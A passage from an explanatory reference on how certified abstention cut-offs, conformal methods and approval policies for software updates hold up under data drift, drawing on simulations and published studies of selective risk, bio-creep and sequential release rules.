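For a limit of 1 percent, 99 held-out cases with no losses are enough, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson. But the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over possible held-out samples. An unlucky sample could still give the clinic a cut-off with a risk well above the limit, and there is no 95 percent confidence level to bound how often that happens.

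The method limits unreviewed errors as a share of all patients, including those the clinic sends to review, and not selective risk, which is the error rate among unreviewed decisions. If that share is 1 percent and coverage is 20 percent, selective risk is 5 percent. The clinic cannot simply substitute selective risk for the loss, because a stricter cut-off can raise selective risk by removing mostly correct decisions. Wang and colleagues examine an earlier method, proposed by some of the same researchers, that searches for the loosest cut-off meeting a limit on selective risk. They calculate that in an example with 25 held-out cases and no drift, the method's selective risk was 20.8 percent, above the limit of 20 percent.

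Even when exchangeability holds, these guarantees cover the average case. A selective risk of 1 percent could be an average of 0.5 percent for nine-tenths of the patients and 5.5 percent for the rest. The guarantees also require the model to stay the same. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee assumes a fixed model with fixed settings for generating answers, so it no longer holds after an update, even if the users and their questions do not change.

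Nobody can confirm exchangeability from the held-out cases alone, since the assumption concerns patients who have not arrived yet.

### How much drift can add

Limited drift can weaken the guarantee for a certified cut-off by only a limited amount. The bound below is this reference's own derivation. It measures drift by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. If total variation is 2 percent, no event's probability changes by more than two percentage points, including the probability that the software accepts a case and is wrong.

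Let α be the selective risk and *c* the coverage before drift, and let ε be the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. The model and cut-off stay the same.

1. Before drift, accepted errors make up α*c* of all cases, and accepted correct decisions make up *c* − α*c*.
2. Drift can raise the share of accepted errors by at most ε, and can lower the share of accepted correct decisions by at most ε.
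3. Selective risk is highest when both happen in full. Accepted errors are then α*c* + ε of all cases, while coverage is still *c*.
4. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the bound:

selective risk after drift ≤ α + ε ÷ *c*

With a selective risk of 1 percent and drift of 2 percent, the bound depends on coverage as follows:

| Coverage before drift | Per 1,000 cases: accepted | Errors before drift | Most errors after drift | Bound on selective risk |
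|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 3% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 22 | 11% |

Under drift, the selective risk of a policy that abstains more can therefore rise further above the certified level. In this example, that policy still makes fewer unreviewed errors in total, 22 instead of 30. An organisation that has promised a maximum error rate for its automatic decisions should look at the last column, while one that cares about the total harm from unreviewed errors should look at the column before it.

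Selective risk reaches the bound only if every change caused by drift turns a correct accepted decision into an error. If the same 20 changes were spread evenly across all 1,000 cases, about four would affect the 200 accepted cases, and selective risk would rise to about 3 percent at every level of coverage.

Both patterns have already appeared at the clinic. When the true risk in the 1 percent group rose to 4 percent, total variation was 1.8 percent and coverage was 62 percent. All the drift was among patients whom the clinic cleared without review, so the share of wrong automatic decisions rose from 1.3 percent to the bound of 4.2 percent. When the odds tripled in every group, total variation was about 6 percent and the bound was 10.9 percent, but the share of wrong automatic decisions was only 3.0 percent because most of the change affected patients who were already going to the reviewer.

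An organisation can use the bound to set a margin for drift. To keep selective risk below 5 percent despite drift of 2 percent, it would have to certify a limit of 3 percent at full coverage or 1 percent at half coverage. At 40 percent coverage or less, no positive limit is strict enough to guarantee this. Choosing ε is difficult because past data can show how much drift has occurred but cannot bound future drift.

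### Adjusting after every outcome

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method that makes no assumption about the size of drift. The method uses prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers. A larger set is more likely to include the true answer but is less informative. A system can use these sets to decide when to abstain, acting only when a set contains a single answer.

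The user chooses a target miss rate, such as 5 percent, for how often the set may leave out the true answer. The method keeps a working rate, which determines how large the next set is, and updates it after each outcome:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (target − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts. With a target of 5 percent and a step size of 0.005, one miss lowers the working rate by 0.475 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the rate by 0.025 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

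Over a long run, the observed miss rate must stay close to the target, however the data change, because the working rate cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. The set includes every possible answer and cannot miss when the working rate is below 0, and it is empty and always misses when the rate is above 1. If the working rate starts at 5 percent, the observed miss rate is guaranteed to be within 19 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1.9 points after 10,000. A larger step size tightens this guarantee but makes the sets vary more from case to case.

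The guarantee applies to the average miss rate over time, so the rate in any one month can be higher. For example, eleven months at 4 percent and one at 16 percent average 5 percent, if each month has the same number of cases. After the bad month, the method produces larger sets, which helps later patients. The average also includes sets of every size, so a system that acts only on single-answer sets may have a higher error rate on those.

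The method requires knowing whether each set contained the true answer. In breast screening, complete outcomes would arrive years too late to protect the women screened in the meantime. An organisation might get some answers sooner from its fallback, but only for cases on which the system abstained. If it assumed that every unreviewed decision was right until someone complained, the working rate would rise and the sets would shrink, possibly while the true error rate was rising.

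Like a fixed threshold, adaptive conformal inference can be audited. Its cut-off moves, but the organisation can publish the target and step size in advance, and an auditor with the outcomes can check every adjustment.

### Release after repeated checks

A different problem arises when software gets several attempts at the same task. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study systems that generate an answer, score it and revise it until they release an answer or stop without releasing one. Suppose a system releases an answer as soon as its score reaches a level that failing answers reach only 5 percent of the time. If the scores were independent, a system that could not solve the task would still have a 40 percent chance of releasing something within ten attempts. A company that keeps submitting new versions for approval gets similar extra chances, and simulated approval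 policies have their own error bounds for this problem.

An always-valid rule keeps the risk of a false release within a set limit, α, however many times the system checks. Cho and Sun's rule keeps a running measure of evidence, called an e-process, which starts at 1. After each attempt, the system multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 if the task is beyond the system's ability. In that case, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the evidence ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For a limit of 5 percent, the system releases an answer when the evidence reaches 20. The same mathematics can provide drift alarms that allow continuous monitoring.

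To choose the factors, Cho and Sun collect wrong answers that nevertheless had high scores. They compare each new score with this reference pool and calculate a p-value:

(1 + number of pool scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (pool size + 1)

The factor is above 1 for a low p-value and below 1 for a high one. In their programming experiment, an answer that passed all 30 visible tests had a p-value of 14.6 percent, because 24 of the 170 wrong answers in the pool also passed. One perfect score was weak evidence, but the evidence from repeated perfect scores accumulated. On one task, the system found a correct answer on its second attempt but did not release one until its seventh, when the evidence passed the level for a 10 percent limit.

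At the 10 percent limit, the rule released no answers on 30 tasks the system never solved, and released answers on 77 percent of the 148 tasks it solved at least once. With no false releases in 30 tasks, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the false-release rate is 9.5 percent, so the result only just supports the limit.

The guarantee limits the chance that the system releases an answer to a task it cannot solve. The share of released answers that are wrong also depends on how common such tasks are. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, the system releases answers on 80 percent of the tasks it can solve, and 2 percent of those answers are wrong. If the system cannot solve 30 percent of all tasks, Cho and Sun's formula allows up to 4.6 percent of released answers to be wrong. If users start sending harder tasks and that share rises to 90 percent, the original guarantee would still hold, but up to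 37 percent of released answers could be wrong.

Drift can also undermine the guarantee itself. It relies on the reference pool containing wrong answers with scores at least as high, overall, as those the system produces on unsolvable tasks. If new kinds of failure start to get higher scores, the p-values become too small and the evidence grows too quickly. Cho and Sun prove that if the distribution of p-values differs from the assumed one by a total variation of at most ε at every step, the chance of a false release within *T* steps is at most

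α(1 + *M*ε)^*T*

where *M* is the largest factor by which one attempt can multiply the evidence. They illustrate the formula with *M* = 1, but evidence that starts at 1 could then never grow enough to permit a release. With *M* = 4 and drift of 1 percent per step, a limit of 5 percent becomes 7.4 percent over 10 steps and 36 percent over 50. By step 77 the bound is above 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

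The bound is based on the worst case at every step, so actual false releases could be much rarer. It is still a reason to cap the number of attempts, though cost and time limits often cap them already. Cho and Sun also propose rebuilding the reference pool after any change to the generator, the evaluator or the mix of tasks. To do this, someone has to notice the change, then collect and check a new set of wrong answers.

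## Experiments on thresholds and abstention under changed data

Researchers test how badly certified cut-offs and other abstention rules fail under drift by setting a rule on one dataset and applying it to another. In some experiments they keep the same cut-off, so both coverage and the error rate can change. In others they choose a new cut-off on the changed data to reach a set coverage, such as 90 percent, which tests only whether the model is still more confident when it is right. An organisation could hold coverage constant in the same way, because this requires only the model's scores, but without outcomes it would not know the resulting error rate.

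Kamath, Jia and Liang ran an early experiment in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on a mix of such questions and questions from other sources. While keeping its answers 80 percent accurate, the model could answer 48 percent of the questions when it used its own probabilities to decide whether to abstain. Basing that decision on a separate model, trained to predict which answers would be wrong, raised this to 56 percent.

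In the same year, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with shifts that had occurred in practice. One of them, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides from several hospitals, so researchers can train a tumour detector at some hospitals and test it at another. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a system that withholds a prediction when its stated probability is likely to be unreliable. The system can therefore release a prediction with a reliable probability of 60 percent, which an ordinary confidence cut-off might reject.

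### Whether confidence still ranks cases correctly

A model that is right in 80 percent of cases could ideally decide exactly those cases and make no mistakes. If it decided 90 percent of cases, its best possible accuracy would be 80/90, or 88.9 percent. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap. They trace it to unpredictable outcomes, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that rank cases wrongly, small samples, and a remainder that includes drift.

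They tested the effect of drift on small photographs with computer-made corruptions at several severities. The gap widened as the corruption got worse, so abstaining became less effective at removing errors. They report the same problem for Camelyon17 when the test slides came from a different hospital system. They give this result as a curve rather than as error rates, so it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

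A wider gap can come from the data rather than the confidence score. Heavy corruption can destroy the details that distinguish one object from another, and then no score could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

In the preprint *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied satellite and aerial images. They took 16 existing models, half of them trained on such images, and fitted a simple classifier to each one using clear images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities, and had each model abstain on the 10 percent of images where its confidence was lowest. Without abstention, average accuracy over four datasets fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent at the middle cloud setting and 15 percent at the heaviest. The accuracy gained by abstaining shrank to zero as the corruption got worse, and for a few models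 abstaining slightly lowered accuracy.

Part of that decline follows from the lower accuracy itself. Abstaining on a tenth of the images helps most when the model would have misclassified all of them. At 84 percent accuracy, that would raise accuracy by 9.3 points. At 15 percent, it would add only 1.7 points, because most of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

A second measure in the study is more informative. It averages the gap from the ideal over every level of coverage, and it rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 at the middle cloud setting and 0.201 at the heaviest. If a model with accuracy *a* ranked its answers at random, the measure would be about −*a* ln *a*:

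| Cloud setting | Accuracy | Measured gap | Gap with random ranking | Share of the random gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 74% |
| Middle | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 49% |
| Heaviest | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 29% |

The last two columns are rough because they treat an average over many models and datasets as if it described a single model. They suggest that confidence became a much poorer guide to errors under cloud but remained better than chance. Lehmann and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, writing that abstention "cannot defer around confidently wrong predictions".

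Confident errors were common, though. The researchers counted test images that the corruption had moved unusually far in the model's internal representation and that the model got wrong with more than 90 percent confidence. These made up 14 percent of images for models trained on satellite or aerial images and 6 percent for those trained on ordinary photographs. A rule that abstains on the least confident tenth of images seldom catches these errors.

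Checking calibration before release would not have identified the safer models either. The order of the 16 models by calibration error on clear images was almost unrelated to their order at the middle cloud setting. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Cut-offs carried to new tasks

Unlike these two studies, the preprint *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) carried cut-offs over from the original data. It used two small versions of Qwen3, an open language model, which had to choose one answer from a list. It trained both versions on news topics, film reviews and two sets of factual questions, then certified cut-offs for an error rate of at most 10 percent using the fixed-order testing of Learn then Test.

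The researchers then ran each model on nine changed tests, including bank customers' requests with 77 possible categories, financial tweets with 20 topics, exam questions, news with a different mix of topics, and requests that might fit none of the listed categories. In three tests, they kept the task the same but reordered or reworded the options or added a near-duplicate. Each model had three training runs, making 27 tests per model. The runs share test questions, so the failures are not independent.

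| Rule | Small model: coverage | Error | Tests over 10% | Larger model: coverage | Error | Tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 35.8% | – | 100% | 19.9% | – |
| Answer when a conformal prediction set has one option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Cut-off on the top probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Cut-off on a learned error score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
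| Separate cut-offs for known and unknown inputs | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| The stricter cut-off for every input | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

All the abstention rules had lower average error than answering everything, but they left 26 to 67 percent of cases to a fallback. The prediction sets had the highest error because their guarantee does not apply to single-option sets alone.

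The learned score estimates the chance of an error from the top probability, its margin over the next option, the number of options and similar signals. Saeed and colleagues fitted it on the original tasks and on two practice shifts that were not in the tests. The last two rules in the table use a version of this score with extra signals.

The system used separate cut-offs for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which were meant to be stricter for the unfamiliar ones. It measured how far each input lay from the original ones. Nearby inputs got the cut-off certified on the original tasks. Distant inputs got either that cut-off or one certified on the practice shifts, whichever was stricter. This made almost no difference. The practice-shift cut-off was often the looser of the two, so distant inputs often got the same cut-off as nearby ones. At the 10 percent limit, using the original cut-off for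 every input failed as many tests as using separate cut-offs.

Applying the stricter cut-off to all inputs led to fewer failed tests on both models. It also reduced the larger model's coverage from 60.1 to 52.7 percent. The researchers noticed the advantage only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation on new data.

Distance from familiar inputs also fails to detect some changes. In one experiment, researchers deleted the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so every possible answer was wrong. The system still answered about 60 percent of these questions. It classified none of them as unfamiliar, because the text of the question had not changed.

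With a limit of 5 percent instead of 10, the system with separate cut-offs exceeded the limit in none of the 27 tests on either model. But in most runs it could not certify any cut-off, so it answered none of the changed cases with the small model and 1.4 percent with the larger one. A count of violations is therefore informative only when reported with coverage.

The researchers also tried changing the cut-off during use. They simulated streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 that included changed ones, and switched to the stricter cut-off after an alarm. On exam questions, the small model made more than 10 percent errors after the change in 44 percent of streams, compared with 98 percent for the learned score with an unchanged cut-off. For the larger model, the figures were 84 and 100 percent. On requests that might fit no category, the small model did worse with the switch, exceeding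 10 percent errors in 38 percent of streams, compared with 20 percent for the unchanged cut-off. Its coverage fell from 14 to 5 percent, and the few remaining answers were no safer. The systems compared used slightly different scores, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

### When recalibration is enough

Moving or recalibrating a cut-off can repair only some of these failures. Rabanser and Papernot point out that recalibration cannot reduce errors at a given coverage if it keeps the cases in the same order.

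Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides all of a model's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities, and with three or more classes this can change the order of cases. Suppose the raw scores for three classes are 2, 1 and −10 in one case and 2, 0 and 0 in another. The top probabilities are 73 and 79 percent. Dividing the scores by 2 changes these probabilities to 62 and 58 percent, which reverses the order of the two cases. The effect is usually small. On photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the selective-classification gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained models reduced the gap most, because it reordered the cases.

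Rescaling matters more when the organisation carries a cut-off from one dataset to another. In Saeed and colleagues' tests of the small model, the top probability ranked errors almost as well as the learned score, with areas under the risk–coverage curve of 0.229 and 0.228 respectively (lower is better). Yet the top probability failed 15 tests and the learned score only 5, so the main difference must have been where the cut-off fell. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one probability cut-off does not suit tasks with very different numbers of options. A separate cut-off for each task, set on labelled cases, could correct this without a better ranking.

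Rescaling could not have brought the error rate below 10 percent at a useful coverage for the bank requests or the financial tweets. Even among the 5 percent of cases in which the small model was most confident, 30 to 60 percent of the answers were wrong. In the training run that the researchers examined most closely, the learned score's cut-off rejected every bank request and tweet on both models, which was safe but left them all to the fallback.

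Calibration and ranking both failed on the cloudy satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on 400 clear images from each dataset, as an organisation might before it had seen any cloudy ones. For the models trained on satellite or aerial images, the average difference between confidence and accuracy at the middle cloud setting was 40 percentage points both before and after scaling, compared with about 3 points on clear images. Labelled cloudy images would have made it possible to adjust the probabilities better, but most of the damage to the ranking would have remained.

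Replacing the simple classifier with one based on a Gaussian process, which builds uncertainty into its predictions, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often the images are cloudy.

An organisation can distinguish these situations with a sample of recent cases whose outcomes it knows. It sorts the cases by confidence and calculates the error rate above each cut-off. If some cut-off gives an acceptable error rate at a useful coverage, moving the threshold there is enough, though the organisation should certify the new threshold on separate cases. If the model errs too often even on its most confident cases, the organisation needs a different score or model.

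### Artificial and real drift

An artificial shift can be more extreme than any an organisation would tolerate in use. The heaviest cloud setting covers the whole image, and an operator might well stop using a model long before its accuracy fell to 15 percent. Lehmann and colleagues cite the EarthShift benchmark, in which moving similar models to new places, sensors and time periods reduced performance by roughly 15 to 20 percent.

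The reported error rates exclude the fallback's mistakes, so a rule that sends two-thirds of cases to an overworked reviewer looks as safe as one that sends them to an expert with plenty of time.

Malware detection provides a test under real drift, because people who write malware keep changing it. *AURORA*, a preprint by Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), used three collections of Android apps dated between 2012 and 2021. Each classifier started with a year of labelled apps and then classified the later ones month by month. At the end of each month, the simulation revealed the true labels of the 50 to 400 apps the classifier was least certain about, and retrained it.

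The abstention rule had a fixed monthly quota of between 100 and 1,500 apps, to match the time analysts had to review them. Before each month, the researchers used scores from earlier months to find a cut-off that would have rejected that number, and kept it for the whole month. They compared each classifier's results with and without abstention. Without it, a two-class classifier chooses the more probable class, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 50 percent. Of the studies described here, this one most directly compares fixed thresholds with abstention under real drift.

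Whether abstention helped depended on the classifier. On the newest collection, with 400 labels a month, DeepDrebin, a simple neural network, had an F1 score of 84 percent without abstention and 94 percent with it, averaged over all the quotas. F1 combines the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. HCC, a more elaborate system, also scored 84 percent without abstention, but scored between 77 and 83 percent with it, depending on its training data and confidence score.

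F1 can fall when abstention lowers the error rate. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 80, misses 20 and wrongly flags 20 harmless apps, so its F1 is 80 percent and its error rate is 4 percent. If it then abstains on 60 of the apps it caught, 5 it missed and 10 it wrongly flagged, its selective risk, the error rate on the apps it still decides, drops to 2.7 percent. It now catches only 20 of the 35 malicious apps it still decides, and F1 falls to 62 percent. An organisation that monitored only selective risk would see an improvement and miss the fall in F1.

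Abstention raised DeepDrebin's average F1 by ten points, but in the worst month it lowered F1 by 34 points. The rule also did not control the workload well. DeepDrebin's monthly rejections differed from the quota by 52 percent on average, and in one month a version of another system, CADE, rejected more than 1,500 apps when the target was 400. A review team with time for 400 would have had to leave most of these apps waiting or let them through.

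Herzog and colleagues retrained the classifiers every month, so the earlier scores used to set each cut-off would have come from older versions of the classifiers. A missed quota could therefore result from the retraining as well as from the change in apps.

### Cut-offs after a model update

Saeed and colleagues examined updates more directly by retraining their language models on bank requests, financial tweets and requests that might fit no category, then certifying a new cut-off for each task with 160 labelled cases. On the third task, a cut-off certified only on the original tasks would have rejected every case. With the new cut-off, the small model answered 44.5 percent of cases with 4.5 percent errors, and the larger model answered 67 percent with 3.5 percent errors.

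The new cut-offs were less reliable elsewhere. On the original tasks, the small model's error rate was 11.6 percent, above the 10 percent limit. On financial tweets, the small model answered about five of 400 cases and got two wrong, while the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got six wrong. All these results come from a single training run, and the answers on financial tweets are too few to estimate the true error rate reliably. The researchers call certification on 160 cases fragile.

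Under their release rule, each retrained version had to beat the old one on 80 new cases, with a p-value below 0.10, and lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks. As a check, they included a round of retraining on more data from the original tasks, where there was nothing new to learn. The rule rejected this update in every run on both models.

For the larger model, the release rule also rejected every update for financial tweets. The retrained versions were 2.5 to 7.5 points more accurate on the 80 test cases, a net gain of two to six correct answers, too few to pass. Other training methods that always kept their updates ended with 69 to 73 percent accuracy on these tweets, while the model under the release rule ended with 66 percent. Those methods trained the model differently, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. But the rule had to either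 accept an update or return to the old version, and could not wait for more test cases before deciding.

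## Simulated policies for approving new versions

Organisations update software many times, and each approval changes the version that the next candidate has to match. A release rule can therefore be safe for any single update and still let quality fall over a dozen updates. Researchers mostly study this with simulations, because they then know the true quality of every version, including the ones a policy rejects.

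### Bio-creep

Suppose a hospital's software is right in 90 percent of cases, and the hospital accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the current version. If ten successive updates each lower accuracy by half a point, the hospital accepts them all and accuracy falls to 85 percent. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual loss bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be "not much worse" than the one before it.

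Larger test sets do not prevent bio-creep. Every approval in the example is correct under the hospital's rule, so more data would only make each approval more certain. The losses add up because the hospital compares each candidate only with the latest version.

A small test set can let a worse version through if the hospital releases every new version that is not significantly worse than the old one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes this rule from a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. If the old version gets 90 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85 of another 100, the difference is not statistically significant, so the new version passes the looser rule, but it would fail a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin.

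Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens none of the others by more than the allowed margin. Requiring improvement on every measure would stop bio-creep but also block many useful updates, since a change often improves one measure while slightly worsening another.

### Four approval policies

Feng and colleagues wanted a policy that could approve updates automatically under a plan agreed with the regulator in advance. They compared four that test each candidate:

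| Policy | Versions an update must be acceptable against | What the policy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The first version | The error rate of each test |
| Reset | The latest approved version | The error rate of each test |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Every version approved so far | The expected number of bad approvals in a recent period |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | Every version approved so far | Bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements |

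A candidate that does not pass immediately can stay in testing for several periods while more data arrive. These policies can therefore abstain from deciding on a version, unlike the release rule Saeed and colleagues used for their language models.

BAC counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so bio-creep counts as an error. In the simulations, BAC was set to allow an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 periods. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. With one new candidate per period, each is tested at a level of about 1.3 percent, compared with 5 percent under Baseline and Reset. BAC tests a candidate against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't have to divide the level further among the comparisons. Fixed-order testing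 in Learn then Test avoids this division in the same way.

BAC limits errors only within each window, so they can accumulate over time. Over 150 periods, or ten windows, the expected number of bad approvals could reach two. An endless window would limit the total, but the policy would gradually use up its error allowance and approve almost nothing.

BABR lets a developer earn more allowance by proving improvements. It labels an approved version a benchmark if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark, and it limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to one plus the expected number of benchmarks. Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks instead of approvals in this ratio because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equally good versions.

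### Results in a constant population

Feng and colleagues simulated software that sorted patients into two classes, and ran each simulation 50 times. The margin was five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the results for sensitivity. Those for specificity were similar, except that the first version in the retraining simulation had higher specificity.

| Policy | Steady decline: final | Rises and falls: final | Retraining on more data: average over the run | Large improvements: average over the run |
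|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | – | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the steady decline, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse measure alternating between candidates. Approving one update of each kind lowers both measures by 1.25 points. Over 200 periods, Reset approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 79 to 72 percent. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost roughly a point.

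The Baseline policy did badly when candidates improved for 15 periods and then alternately got worse and better. It compared every candidate with the poor first version, so it kept approving versions that were much worse than the current one. A fixed minimum for sensitivity would have the same weakness, because it would allow sensitivity to fall as long as it stayed above the minimum.

Controlling errors lowered average sensitivity when the updates were good. With large improvements, BAC's average was 1.8 points below Reset's. When the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, BAC's average was almost ten points below that of approving everything, though every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95 percent sensitivity. Feng and colleagues describe the loss of good updates as not substantial. This is true of the final versions but less true for the patients seen before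 those versions were approved. Keeping the first version was even worse in every simulation except the steady decline.

### When the ranking of versions changes

The error limits of BAC and BABR assume a constant population. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption by making each version's accuracy rise and fall over time and proposing only versions that were worse on average than the current one. When the accuracy of all versions rose and fell together, BAC still rejected nearly all the proposed versions, because the current version remained more accurate throughout.

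When the versions' performance rose and fell at different times, a poor candidate could stay ahead long enough to be approved. BAC approved an average of 0.8 updates per run, all of them harmful in the long term. Average sensitivity was 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent when the first version was kept. The gap was 14 points at the end of the run, but that figure depends on when in the cycle the simulation stopped.

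BAC therefore tolerates drift that harms all versions alike, but not drift that changes which version is best. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle updates in between.

### Updates that pass by chance

Bio-creep needs no statistical errors, but errors also build up over many updates, as they do over a system's repeated attempts at one task. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the basic formula. If every proposed version is bad and each has a chance η of passing, the chance that at least one passes in *G* attempts is

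1 − (1 − η)^*G*

At 5 percent per test, this comes to 64 percent after 20 updates and 92 percent after 50.

Their remedy is to give each new update a smaller share of a fixed error budget. Update number *r* gets a share of 6/(π²*r*²), or 61 percent for the first, 15 percent for the second and 0.6 percent for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow, so the chance of ever releasing a bad version stays within the budget. Later updates need more test data, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the update number.

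Sun and colleagues applied this to software that runs statistical tests, such as whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. A language model proposed ten updates in a row, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. When a claim was untrue, the software was supposed to make it in at most 5 percent of studies. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8 percent in the drug example and 18.3 percent in an example about launching new product features. Validation kept the rate below 5 percent in both examples, while the software retained 82 and 96 percent, respectively, of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have provided.

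The 5 percent limit is absolute, so the rate of false claims cannot rise gradually through a chain of comparisons. However, Sun and colleagues test each version on newly simulated data, so the guarantee covers only the conditions they simulate. If real studies drift outside those conditions, a version can exceed the limit without failing any test.

When developers reuse real test data, they learn from each result and start to fit their updates to the test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) represents the possible approvals and rejections as a tree and corrects for every path a developer could take through it.

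Many teams accept any update that improves their validation score. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this practice on five collections of datasets and checked each accepted update on separate data. Between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the accepted updates brought no improvement or made the model worse. Among updates that had appeared to gain half a point or less, the share was 38 to 64 percent.

Sunaryono's alternative uses two-thirds of the validation data to choose an update and the remaining third to test it, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a margin. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement fell from 20 percent to zero. This reduction is statistically clear across tasks, but not across the six sources they came from. The data for choosing and testing updates came from the same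 datasets, so the experiments are better evidence about how the method handles chance than about how it handles drift.

Accepting changes that look better only by chance can also make software worse step by step. *PACE* (2026) reports an experiment with a small language model in which accepting every apparent gain led to about 15 changes and left true accuracy lower than at the start. A sequential test that accumulated evidence across cases accepted almost none of those changes, and accuracy stayed level.

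### Learning which policy to use

No policy in the 2019 simulations was best in every setting, and an organisation seldom knows in advance which setting it is in. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method called learning to approve, or L2A, which runs several policies side by side and shifts towards those that have recently done well. The four basic candidates are:

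- Abstention only, which never uses a model and sends every case to the fallback.
- Blind approval, which nearly always adopts the newest version.
- Repeated t-tests, which look for versions that are not much worse than abstaining and choose the one with the best record.
- MarkovHedge, an existing algorithm that spreads its weight over several versions and abstention, and adjusts the weights as losses arrive.

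All the policies have equal weight at the start. After each period, L2A calculates the average loss that each would have had on the latest labelled cases, and updates the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

The learning rate λ averaged 1.6 in the simulations. If one policy consistently has a loss of 0.10 and another 0.20, the first policy's weight relative to the second's grows by a factor of about 1.17 each period, or about fivefold over ten periods.

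Abstaining incurs a fixed, known loss, δ, for every case. L2A can always move its weight to abstention, so its risk, meaning its average loss, cannot go far above δ. This loss need not be an error rate. Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the expected average loss over the whole run is at most δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. The loss in a single period can exceed this limit.

The proof holds only if no version's expected loss rises above its recent average by more than a known amount. Within that limit, drift can be adversarial and can even respond to the policy's decisions. Feng allows for this because software can change the behaviour of the doctors who use it.

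### L2A in simulations and replays

Each simulation covered 50 periods, with 75 labelled cases in each, and Feng repeated it 15 times. She set the abstention cost to the risk of the first version and the margin to 60 percent of that cost. The four settings were:

| Setting | Drift | Quality of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shifts | The population changes whenever the t-test policy approves a version | The new version becomes worse than abstaining |
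| Small, frequent shifts | A small random change every four periods | The developer varies how much past data to train on |
| Stable, good updates | None | Versions improve as data accumulate |
| Stable, unreliable updates | None | Most versions are harmful |

Repeated t-tests worked well in the stable settings but badly under targeted shifts, while MarkovHedge did the opposite. A version of L2A with 12 candidate policies matched or beat the best of the four basic policies in every setting. Under small, frequent shifts it was clearly better than all four, because it found a combination of parameter values that none of them used. L2A's abstention rate rose under targeted shifts and fell when the population was stable.

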